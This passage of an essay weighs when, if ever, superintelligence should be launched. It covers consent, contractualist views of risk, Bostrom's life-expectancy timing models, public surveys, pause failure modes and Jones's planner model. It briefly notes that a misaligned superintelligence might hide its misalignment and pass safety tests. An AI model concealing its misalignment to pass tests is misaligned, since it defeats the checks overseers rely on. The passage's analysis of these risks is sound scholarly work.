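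Even if hypothetical consent mattered, the answer would depend on the preferences of the people imagined giving it. On Bostrom's figures, people who want only to maximise their expected years of life would accept enormous risks. Häggström doubts that real people are like this. He suspects that the average person, asked what probability of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would think the question absurd. He cites no survey to support this guess. Some might reply that such people are confused about their own preferences and would agree with Bostrom if they thought harder. Häggström calls this reply paternalistic, and says he can tolerate some kinds of paternalism, but not one that offers people long lives at a 95% risk that everyone dies.

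The imaginary people would also have to know how dangerous the launch was, and nobody could tell them. The expert estimates of the probability of doom that Growiec and Prettner collect run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). It makes little sense to ask what fully informed people would accept when the best-informed people alive disagree this much.

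The risks people accept for themselves may be a poor guide to the risks they would accept for everyone. Growiec and Prettner suggest that we may be more willing to risk our own deaths than humanity's extinction, because having children hedges only against our own deaths. They trace this to evolution, citing work by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. A population that keeps taking risks shared by all its members will eventually die out, so natural selection should favour greater aversion to these than to risks that each individual faces separately.

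The evolutionary story is speculative, but the preference is coherent. A heart patient could accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery and refuse a 10% risk that everyone, including her, dies. This is a serious weakness in the surgery analogy because it would remain even if everyone on Earth had the same heart disease and wanted the operation.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists ask what we can justify to each person, and try to do without consent, actual or imagined. T. M. Scanlon gave the standard version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Whether a person's objection is reasonable depends on how badly the principle would affect her, compared with how badly the alternatives would affect others. Contractualists compare individual objections rather than adding them up,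 so a million people's headaches don't outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge risky policies ex ante or ex post. On the ex ante view, the strength of each person's complaint depends on both how likely she is to be harmed and how bad the harm would be. On the ex post view, the complaint of anyone who ends up harmed has the full weight of that harm, however unlikely it was.

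Suppose a new kind of aircraft exposes everyone on Earth to a one-in-a-million risk of death from falling debris. With eight billion people, about 8,000 would die. On the ex ante view, which considers the risk each person faces beforehand, nobody has much of a complaint, and cheaper flights could easily be worth the risk. The ex post view considers the outcome instead, and the 8,000 who die have a complaint that no passenger's saving can match, so the aircraft must not fly. But the same reasoning seems to prohibit ordinary aviation and most construction work. Scanlon began with something like the ex post view, qualified by the idea that we need only take reasonable precautions, but later moved towards the ex ante view.

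Johann Frick defends the ex ante form in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed limb. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Any parent would choose the second vaccine for her own child. Yet about a thousand children would die, and ex post each of them would have a stronger complaint than any child left with a paralysed limb by the first. Frick thinks we may give the children the vaccine that each of their parents would choose.

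Frick recognises that judging a policy by people's prospects alone can justify too much. If scientists kidnapped a few people at random for lethal medical experiments, the discoveries might improve everyone's chances of survival, including those of the people who later turned out to be the victims. He replies that we must be able to justify each stage of a policy when we reach it. Once the victims are known, nobody could justify the experiments to them. A launch that either works or kills everyone at once would pass this test, because nobody knowingly picks a victim at any stage. But if transformative AI arrives through a long series of releases, developers would have to justify each release afresh in light of what the last one revealed.

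It isn't clear what ex post contractualists should say about extinction. If the aircraft had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and would otherwise harm nobody, there would almost certainly be no victims and therefore no complaints, but if there were any victims, everyone would be among them. The ex post view is most persuasive when we know that somebody will lose but not who. Here we don't know whether anybody will lose, and it seems odd either to ignore how unlikely that is or to start discounting complaints for it after all.

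The two forms also differ on whether a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone is different from one that is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people a launch kills, so his method treats the two launches alike. Ex ante contractualists have to agree. Ex post, the 800 million victims of the second launch would have about the strongest complaint possible, but so would many of the people who would die of old age if nobody launched anything.

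Contractualism may also give surprising weight to the interests of people near death. Suppose launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while launching in ten years would be perfectly safe. A healthy man of 20 has a 90% chance of a very long life if the launch is now and about 99% if it is later. A woman of 90 also has a 90% chance if the launch is now, but perhaps only 10% if it is later, because she will probably die before then. Launching now lowers his chance by nine percentage points, while waiting lowers hers by 80. Contractualism doesn't allow people's complaints to be added together, so her larger complaint prevails even if she is the only 90-year-old in the world and billions of people are in his position.

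Most people would find this very hard to accept. Contractualists could reply that he has a stronger complaint than she does, because the launch does something to him while waiting only fails to rescue her. That may well be right, but the argument then depends almost entirely on the distinction between killing and failing to save.

### Who decides now

In practice, a developer or a president may never ask these questions. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take the gamble. They suspect that these people have an "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk", judging by their careers and public appearances. Competition or geopolitics might also make leaders feel they have no choice but to take it. If so, humanity would act as though it were much less cautious than the average human, or even as though it enjoyed the gamble.

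This is an inference from how a handful of famous people have lived, and nobody has measured their attitudes to extinction. People who found or run companies like these may plausibly be unusually comfortable with risk, but willingness to lose a fortune doesn't imply willingness to risk human extinction. Häggström draws a similar conclusion from the closing paragraph of an essay by Amodei. He reads it as a sign that Amodei sees himself as a superhero and might launch without asking the rest of us. The last paragraph of an essay is weak evidence about anyone's character, but it is more worrying that the outcome would depend on Amodei's character at all.

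The people in charge could also be too cautious. Bostrom points out that they might always come from groups who are neither very old nor very ill, and who could therefore accept a delay of decades. By the time the postponed date arrived, other healthy leaders would have replaced them, with their own reasons for delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen if a single dominant company or an international body controlled the timing. Either way, the people deciding would be following their own interests, and everyone else's survival would depend on their decision.

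When companies have restrained themselves so far, they have mostly set their own terms. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. A company with a lead over its rivals could also use some of that lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But such a pause would be short, since he estimates that any company's lead is a small number of months, and the public has no say in when a company pauses or resumes.

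Even if all the developers were careful and public-spirited, they would face a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone, and she may well be the most optimistic because she has made a mistake.

Suppose that launching would be unsafe, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them launches. With ten developers, that chance would be about 65%.

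Real developers are not independent. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests, so they would often make the same mistake. If their errors coincided perfectly, the risk would fall back to 10%. Competition could raise the risk, because developers afraid of losing the race have a motive to believe their systems are safe, and each could then be wrong more than 10% of the time.

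Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by acting only if most of the others would. If a launch needed three of the five developers to judge it safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would drop below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would make that chance negligible, but it would also block many safe launches. If launching was safe and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, at least one would block it 41% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's right to refuse a risk, because a developer who cared only about getting the answer right would still have a good reason to ask others before going ahead.

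### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The second condition is close to Häggström's majority, but the statement doesn't specify how much buy-in is enough or which public must give it.

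The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. But "proven safe" is an easy condition to support. It could have been chosen by someone who would tolerate a 1% risk of extinction, someone who would tolerate none, or someone who wants the technology as soon as possible and assumes that the proof will come soon.

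In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation. The preference appeared in all seven countries, though in China it was too small to rule out chance.

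The survey also gives some support to Growiec and Prettner's worry. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other respondents, although this group is much broader than the heads of AI companies.

People agreed less about who should be in charge. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to companies, but Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Chinese respondents favoured national rules over international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules. China and the United States are the two dominant AI powers, so this is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to seek the whole world's consent to a launch. The proposals also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and people who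 want safety first in those areas might think differently about a gamble between extinction and a cure for ageing.

Many people may not have thought about that gamble. Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, reports a series of surveys in which American adults named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% included AI or something similar, such as robots. In the latest survey, of 300 people recruited online, 24% did. Otto calls the method rough and says some participants clearly didn't take the questions seriously, but he is confident that awareness is rising. He also thinks majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely.

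None of these questions asks how much risk people would accept. A useful question would need to state the probability of catastrophe, what people would get if the launch succeeded, and whether the alternative was a later launch or none. The answers would probably change a good deal with each of those details, and with how far respondents believed the figures.

Even a perfectly worded poll would not amount to consent. Two thousand people can't give permission for everyone else, and they don't think they are giving it when they answer a pollster's questions. Polls are more useful as evidence against a claim of hypothetical consent. Doctors may presume that an unconscious man wants an operation, but not if his wife produces a letter in which he refuses it. A developer who claims that people would agree to the risk if asked is in a similar position when most people polled say no.

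## What timing serves the people alive now

Nobody can consent to a launch on everyone's behalf, but we can still ask which date would be best for the people it affects. Bostrom tries to answer this for people who already exist. He judges each date mainly by how many years of life they could expect, then adds complications to see whether the answer changes. In most versions the best wait is under ten years, and the risk at launch is often far higher than people would accept on a flight.

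### Launch or never

The launch-or-never threshold of about 97% depends heavily on the assumption that a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years instead of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable p would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer, using the rule

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of her life before and after. With 20 extra years and life twice as good, the threshold rises from 33% to 67%. With life ten times as good, it reaches 93%.

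One commenter on LessWrong asked how the choice looks to someone who doesn't value living for centuries, since most societies give radical life extension no priority. By the same rule, the highest risk worth taking would be 50% if a launch made life twice as good but no longer, and zero if it made life neither better nor longer.

### How long to wait

People who refuse to launch today may be willing to launch later, once the system is safer. Bostrom's timing model starts with a yearly risk of death of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years. After a successful launch the risk drops to m₁ = 1/1,400. Safety work meanwhile reduces the catastrophe probability by a fixed fraction each year, so that a launch after t years has a risk of p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. A person's expected remaining years are then

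E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she would then expect. The launch time that makes the total largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if this comes out negative, she should want a launch at once.

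Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. Waiting one year lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, so the chance of success rises by five percentage points. She has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half the time the launch would have killed her anyway, so she loses only about 1.25 points. Waiting is worthwhile at first, but less so each year, because the risk falls by smaller amounts and she would miss a launch that is more likely to succeed if she died waiting. The gain and the loss balance after about 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Measured from today, her life expectancy is about 910 years if the launch happens then, compared with 700 if it happens now.

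A 19% risk is slightly worse than one turn at Russian roulette. The risk is acceptable in the model because another year of safety work would save fewer of the people now alive than would die of other causes during that year.

The best time to launch depends heavily on the starting risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that it is best to launch immediately when the starting risk is 5%, wait eight months when it is 20%, and wait nearly 14 years when it is 80%. The speed of safety work has a less obvious effect. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about four years if the risk halves every year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting achieves so little. If safety work achieves nothing, an immediate launch is best even when the starting risk is 95%, a result that Häggström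 singles out in his criticism of Bostrom's paper.

Constant mortality is a simplification, and probably a more important one than it looks. Bostrom chose a death rate of 2.5% a year to produce the right life expectancy, but most people die old. By his figures, about 62 million people die each year, which is around 0.8% of the world's population and less than a third of the rate in the model. Over a ten-year wait, the actual death rate matters more than the average lifespan. Putting 0.8% into his formula gives a best wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. This overcorrects, since the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they grew older, so the best wait is probably somewhere in between.

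### Discounting, better lives and caution

Some people care less about a benefit simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. When Bostrom discounts each future year by 3%, the best wait in the 50% example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

Discounting changes the wait only slightly here, but it greatly reduces what people stand to gain. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is therefore worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much. If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 44%. Someone facing a fixed 50% risk would therefore launch immediately without discounting but never launch with it. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces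 very long delays unless the discount rate is quite high, but this is true only if safety work reduces the risk reasonably fast. In his table, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

The best wait is shorter if life would be better after a launch. In the main example, if life after a launch is twice as good as life now and the discount rate stays at 3%, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. A higher discount rate can then shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% cuts the wait to 5.7 years, though the same increase would lengthen the wait if life after a launch were no better than now.

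The prospect of a wonderful future justifies only so much haste, because the better that future would be, the more people would lose by dying in the launch. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be a million times better.

Bostrom then allows for people caring less about each extra year as their lives get longer, which also makes them more cautious about gambling. He makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure from health economics, so twice as many years are worth about 1.7 times as much. This adjustment lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, with about a 21% risk at launch.

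He concludes that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't radically alter the picture. In his model, though, someone with 40 years left would, leaving discounting aside, accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living another 102 years. Even at the most cautious setting he tries, she would accept the flip for about 116 years. Anyone who would refuse that offer is more cautious than everyone in the model.

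### Pausing once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that a system is ready to launch today and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom's later models separate the time until AGI is available from any deliberate pause after that. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work, followed by slower progress as they run out of easy problems.

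In a typical version, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If a system starts with a 50% risk, the risk falls to about 35% after the first 3.6 months and 26% a year later. Bostrom finds that the best time to launch this system is after 1.3 years, when the risk has reached 26%.

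The best pauses in his tables often last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where he assumed progress would slow. This is a good argument for pausing while safety work is going quickly, but weak evidence about how long a pause should last, because nobody knows when progress would slow.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up the development of AGI. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and safety work would cut the starting risk of 50% by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to develop AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the decade of preparation raises the risk at launch from about 16% to 26%, but people get their long lives almost nine years sooner than if the world neither hurried nor paused. The calculation assumes that researchers would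 make the same rapid progress during the pause no matter how little they had prepared. If ten years of study would have taught them what to test, the calculation overstates the case for hurrying.

His last model adds safety tests. Nobody knows the system's true risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time, and one with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time, so a single pass is strong evidence against the worst cases but does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

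The tests replace a fixed launch date with a rule to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. If AGI is available now and progress slows in the way described above, the tests delay the average launch from 3.9 years to just over five and lower the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. With somewhat faster safety work in the later years, they instead bring the launch forward by about two years, at slightly greater risk. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. The results also have to reflect how safe the system is. Häggström, in a comment on Amodei's views, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. A system that could do this would pass the tests however dangerous it was.

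### The old, the ill and the poor

An average can hide serious conflicts between different people's interests. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, if they consider only their own prospects.

Bostrom gives no figures for particular groups, but they can be calculated from his formula by changing only m₀. The table below shows the results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. It counts only years of life, without discounting. Only the figure for the average person's best wait is Bostrom's own.

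| Years left without a launch | Best wait | Risk at that launch | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in 9.4 years | Expected years if launched in 12.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 years | 48% | 700 | 450 | 350 |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% | 700 | 910 | 900 |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% | 700 | 980 | 1,000 |

In this example, someone with ten years left would want a launch in about four months, even though it would have a nearly 50% chance of killing everyone. If the world waits for the average person's best date, she loses more than a third of her life expectancy. Someone with 60 years left would lose very little by waiting until then, but an immediate launch would reduce her life expectancy by about 30%.

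Real people would disagree more than people in the model do. In the model, a woman with ten years left has the same 10% chance of dying every year, because her frailty never increases. A man with 60 years left has a 1.7% chance, but the actual risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is about 0.07% a year, the same as Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. A launch in his twenties would give him no more life expectancy than waiting, as long as the system was still getting safer.

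Love for other people reduces the conflict a little. An old woman may want to delay transformative AI for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that a young man may want to hurry it for his parents' sake. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

The claim about poor people also assumes that they would get the medicine. A commenter on Bostrom's post asked what happens if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then barely rise above 40 years, and everyone else would have taken the risk without benefiting. If a poor person with 40 years left has a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving the treatment and otherwise lives as before, her launch-or-never threshold falls from 97% to about 25%. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most, but it is hard to make a claim about what the poor should want without addressing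 it.

### Giving priority to the worse off

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter wait for transformative AI, because the people who gain most from hurrying are often the worst off. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

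The best time to wait can depend heavily on whose years count for more. Suppose half the population has ten years left and half has 60, with the risk again starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year. The best wait is about four years if everyone's expected years count equally, a little over two if the older group's years count double, and nearly seven if the younger group's years count double. A supporter of the priority view therefore has to decide which group is worse off.

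The old have less time left, which seems a misfortune, but they have also had more life already. Bostrom rejects counting past years alone as an advantage. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has had less life, but it seems implausible that this gives him the stronger claim. Bostrom finds it more reasonable to compare total lifespans, which are the same for both. In rich countries this comparison tends to favour the old, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress that people who are about 80 now will miss. He is unsure about poor countries, where many children die young.

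Bostrom accepts, however, that the best wait would be significantly longer on what he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that it is bad to die before about 70 but that living much longer makes a person little better off. The young then have the stronger claim, because they have not yet had their 70 years and a failed launch could deprive them of the rest. A successful launch would also be worth less, because most of the 1,400 years would have very little value, although a better quality of life would still count.

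He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and pain that now come with it. A 90-year-old with the body of a 20-year-old and her friends still around her would have every reason to go on living. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

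This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that life after 70 is worthless, and the patients deserve to be believed. It works less well against the related "fair innings" view, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote. Supporters of that view can agree that a 90-year-old would enjoy another century and still think that a child should have her first 70 years before anybody gets a second 70, so they would object to a launch that risks killing the child to save the 90-year-old.

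Using the priority view to justify haste has a further difficulty. Bostrom measures how badly off people are by the lives they would have without a launch. But a ten-year-old killed by a failed launch has a shorter life than almost anyone who dies of old age while waiting. If priority goes to whoever ends up worst off, the child has a very strong claim, which counts in favour of caution.

### What people want besides more years

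Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that the model leaves out things ordinary people want: happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and noted that most people already use devices they can't explain. He agreed that people prefer the world not to end, but said this belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has set aside and may never write.

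That last omission is the most damaging, because the preference belongs to people now alive. A model of what serves them should arguably include that preference even if nobody else's interests count.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and compared the paper's point of view to that of someone who would kill other people to avoid dying himself. He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose a medieval king with 40 years left was offered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of ending the human race. He would have had to accept, since 5% of 1,400 years is 70, more than the 40 he had left. Bostrom replied that governments usually act on an even narrower basis, caring little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. That may describe governments accurately, but it does little to justify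 the point of view. His better defence is that he does not endorse it as a whole. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies.

Another commenter rebuilt the timing model to see how much a little concern for later generations would change it. He started with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, where the best wait is eight months and gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. This sacrifice reduces the risk so much because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date. Bostrom's optimum is therefore a much weaker argument for haste than it appears, since present people could wait considerably longer and lose only a modest share of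 their expected years.

The model also treats death as the worst possible result. A commenter suggested that a launch might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Another reader thought Bostrom had deliberately excluded this possibility as arcane, but tyranny is a familiar danger. If lives in servitude were as bad as lives after a successful launch would be good, and lasted as long, a 10% chance of servitude would cancel out a 10% chance of success.

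### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if people could live much longer without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees. He gives the example of a world where people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal, because most people now alive would still be around. About as many of them would die during that wait as would die in a wait of less than ten years today.

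A commenter complained that after admitting this, Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He models eight schedules of safety progress in detail, but considers better medicine only by asking what would happen if mortality fell. The criticism is fair, because if there is a substantial chance of effective anti-ageing treatment within 20 or 30 years, it should affect the main results, especially for the young.

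Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, observed that the launch-or-never argument works just as well for cryonics if p is the chance that cryonics fails. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. A small chance of a very long life is worth taking when the alternative is certain death, and a failed attempt kills nobody else.

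Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would favour a later launch. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anybody signs up. Longevity research has also been slow so far. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to make any pause as late as possible. He also worried that war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could kill huge numbers of people while everyone waited for better medicine. He thought that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

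### A calculation and a recommendation

Bostrom draws no policy from his models, partly because, he says, trying to change the launch date could have other important effects.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom present reckless conclusions and then say they were only the output of a calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if the analysis they postpone might come too late to matter. He is very afraid that policymakers might take the paper literally.

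Kulveit similarly worried that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, then fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He said the same was true of much of his other writing, and that he had no particular talent for staying on message.

The paper invites some of this. Its conclusion says that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding that this holds only from the point of view it adopts. One version says it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the version on LessWrong rightly says only that this is "plausible". But misleading emphasis doesn't make the calculations wrong, and governments would be foolish to ignore the interests of the sick and old merely because someone might exaggerate them.

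### How a pause could go wrong

Even if the best date is years away, trying to reach it could do harm. Besides driving AI work into secret or military projects, and the other dangers of enforcement, Bostrom describes several ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It could come too early. People would see little benefit and be less willing to pause again when it mattered.
- It could lead to bad rules. Companies would fill in forms and slow down useful products without reducing the serious risks.
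- It could store up a sudden jump. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI development stopped, developers could make much larger and more dangerous leaps when it resumed, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between.
- It could increase conflict. Governments might conclude that AI was even more important than they had thought, or accuse one another of cheating on an agreement.
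- It could become permanent. A short moratorium might turn into a ban that nobody ever lifted, so that the benefits never arrived.

He adds that campaigning for a pause has dangers even if no pause follows. If nothing terrible happens, people may stop listening to the campaigners. Some activists might turn violent, and AI companies might respond by pushing safety researchers aside.

These failures are all possible, but listing them does little to show how likely each one is. Some also require opposite mistakes. A pause too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban, and a pause strict enough to cover chips and algorithms would avoid the sudden jump. One could list just as many ways that hurrying might go wrong, including everyone dying. Bostrom does mention that calls for a pause could do good even if they fail, such as by bringing more money to safety research.

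The list is more useful for comparing kinds of pause. A government moratorium could last longer than a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to continue after it was no longer needed, especially if it grew out of a popular movement against AI. Letting developers launch once they meet a safety standard might be better in theory, though he doubts that officials could write a precise enough standard. A worldwide ban with effective inspections might prevent countries from moving AI development into their militaries, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban became permanent.

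He looks more favourably on limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, neither could pause alone without falling behind. They might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. The pause would then fall just before launch, when safety work achieves most in his models, and it would have an end date. The two governments would also have to recognise when they had reached that point.

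## How much risk a planner acting for the public would accept

Bostrom counts years of life and gets a separate answer for each kind of person. Economists who study the same gamble usually ask what a social planner would do. The planner is an imaginary official who chooses for everyone and wants to maximize total welfare. The aim is to find the best choice by a stated standard and compare it with what companies and governments actually do.

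Economists normally give the planner the preferences of a single "representative" person with average income, patience and dislike of risk. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but a model with only one person leaves out every conflict between old and young or rich and poor. It also assumes that humanity should treat its own extinction the way that person treats her own death.

### Jones's cutoff

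Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024. In his main model the planner can either adopt advanced AI or never adopt it. With probability p, adopting it kills everyone at once. Otherwise the economy grows much faster, and people may also live longer. If W₀ is expected welfare without AI, W₁ is expected welfare if AI succeeds, and being dead counts as zero, then adopting AI is better whenever

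p < 1 − W₀/W₁

If success would double welfare, the planner should accept any risk below 50%. If success would raise welfare by only a tenth, the limit is about 9%.

The hard part is estimating how much better off AI would make people. Jones assumes that consumption (what people spend on goods and services) would grow by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what she consumes in a year. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death.

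The other ingredient is how much good extra consumption does, which depends on a number called relative risk aversion, or γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her utility, however rich she already is. If γ is 2, and c is her consumption as a multiple of today's average, Jones's figures give

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Her utility today is therefore 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75, but no amount of consumption can raise it to 7. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded. With a γ of 1 or less, utility is unbounded.

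The table shows the highest extinction risk that Jones's planner would accept in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, unlimited wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, which by itself would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually make people rich anyway, and it already delivers half of that gain. Unlimited wealth would add only the other half, so the acceptable risk also falls by half, to 7.1%.

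With a γ of exactly 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, as most people probably would, and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. Growiec and Prettner also think most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, but they warn that applying such numbers to human extinction is "uncharted territory". There is no particular reason why the same γ should describe how quickly extra money loses value to a person as she gets richer, how evenly she wants to spread her spending over time, and how much risk of everyone's death she would accept.

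### One curve for rich and poor

In a simpler version of the model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. With a γ of 1, the best plan is to run it for 40 years. The total risk of extinction is then one in three, and people are 55 times richer if they survive. With a γ of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the planner should never switch the AI on, even with a γ of 1.

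The planner stops the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the first case, that ratio is ten. With a γ of 2, the value of a year of life reaches ten when a person consumes 1.57 times today's American average. Someone who starts at the average gets there quickly. By the same formula, someone who starts at a quarter of the average would want the AI to run for about 18 years and would accept a 17% chance of extinction. Someone who already consumes twice the average would never want it switched on.

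So people with identical attitudes to risk would disagree because some are richer than others. In an interview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones said that an extra thousand dollars is worth far more to a poor person, so poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones.

The formula breaks down for the very poor. For anyone consuming less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c is negative, which implies that they would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and plainly consider their lives worth living. Jones fitted his curve to the value Americans place on their lives, so his results are best read as advice to a planner for the United States.

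### Longer lives

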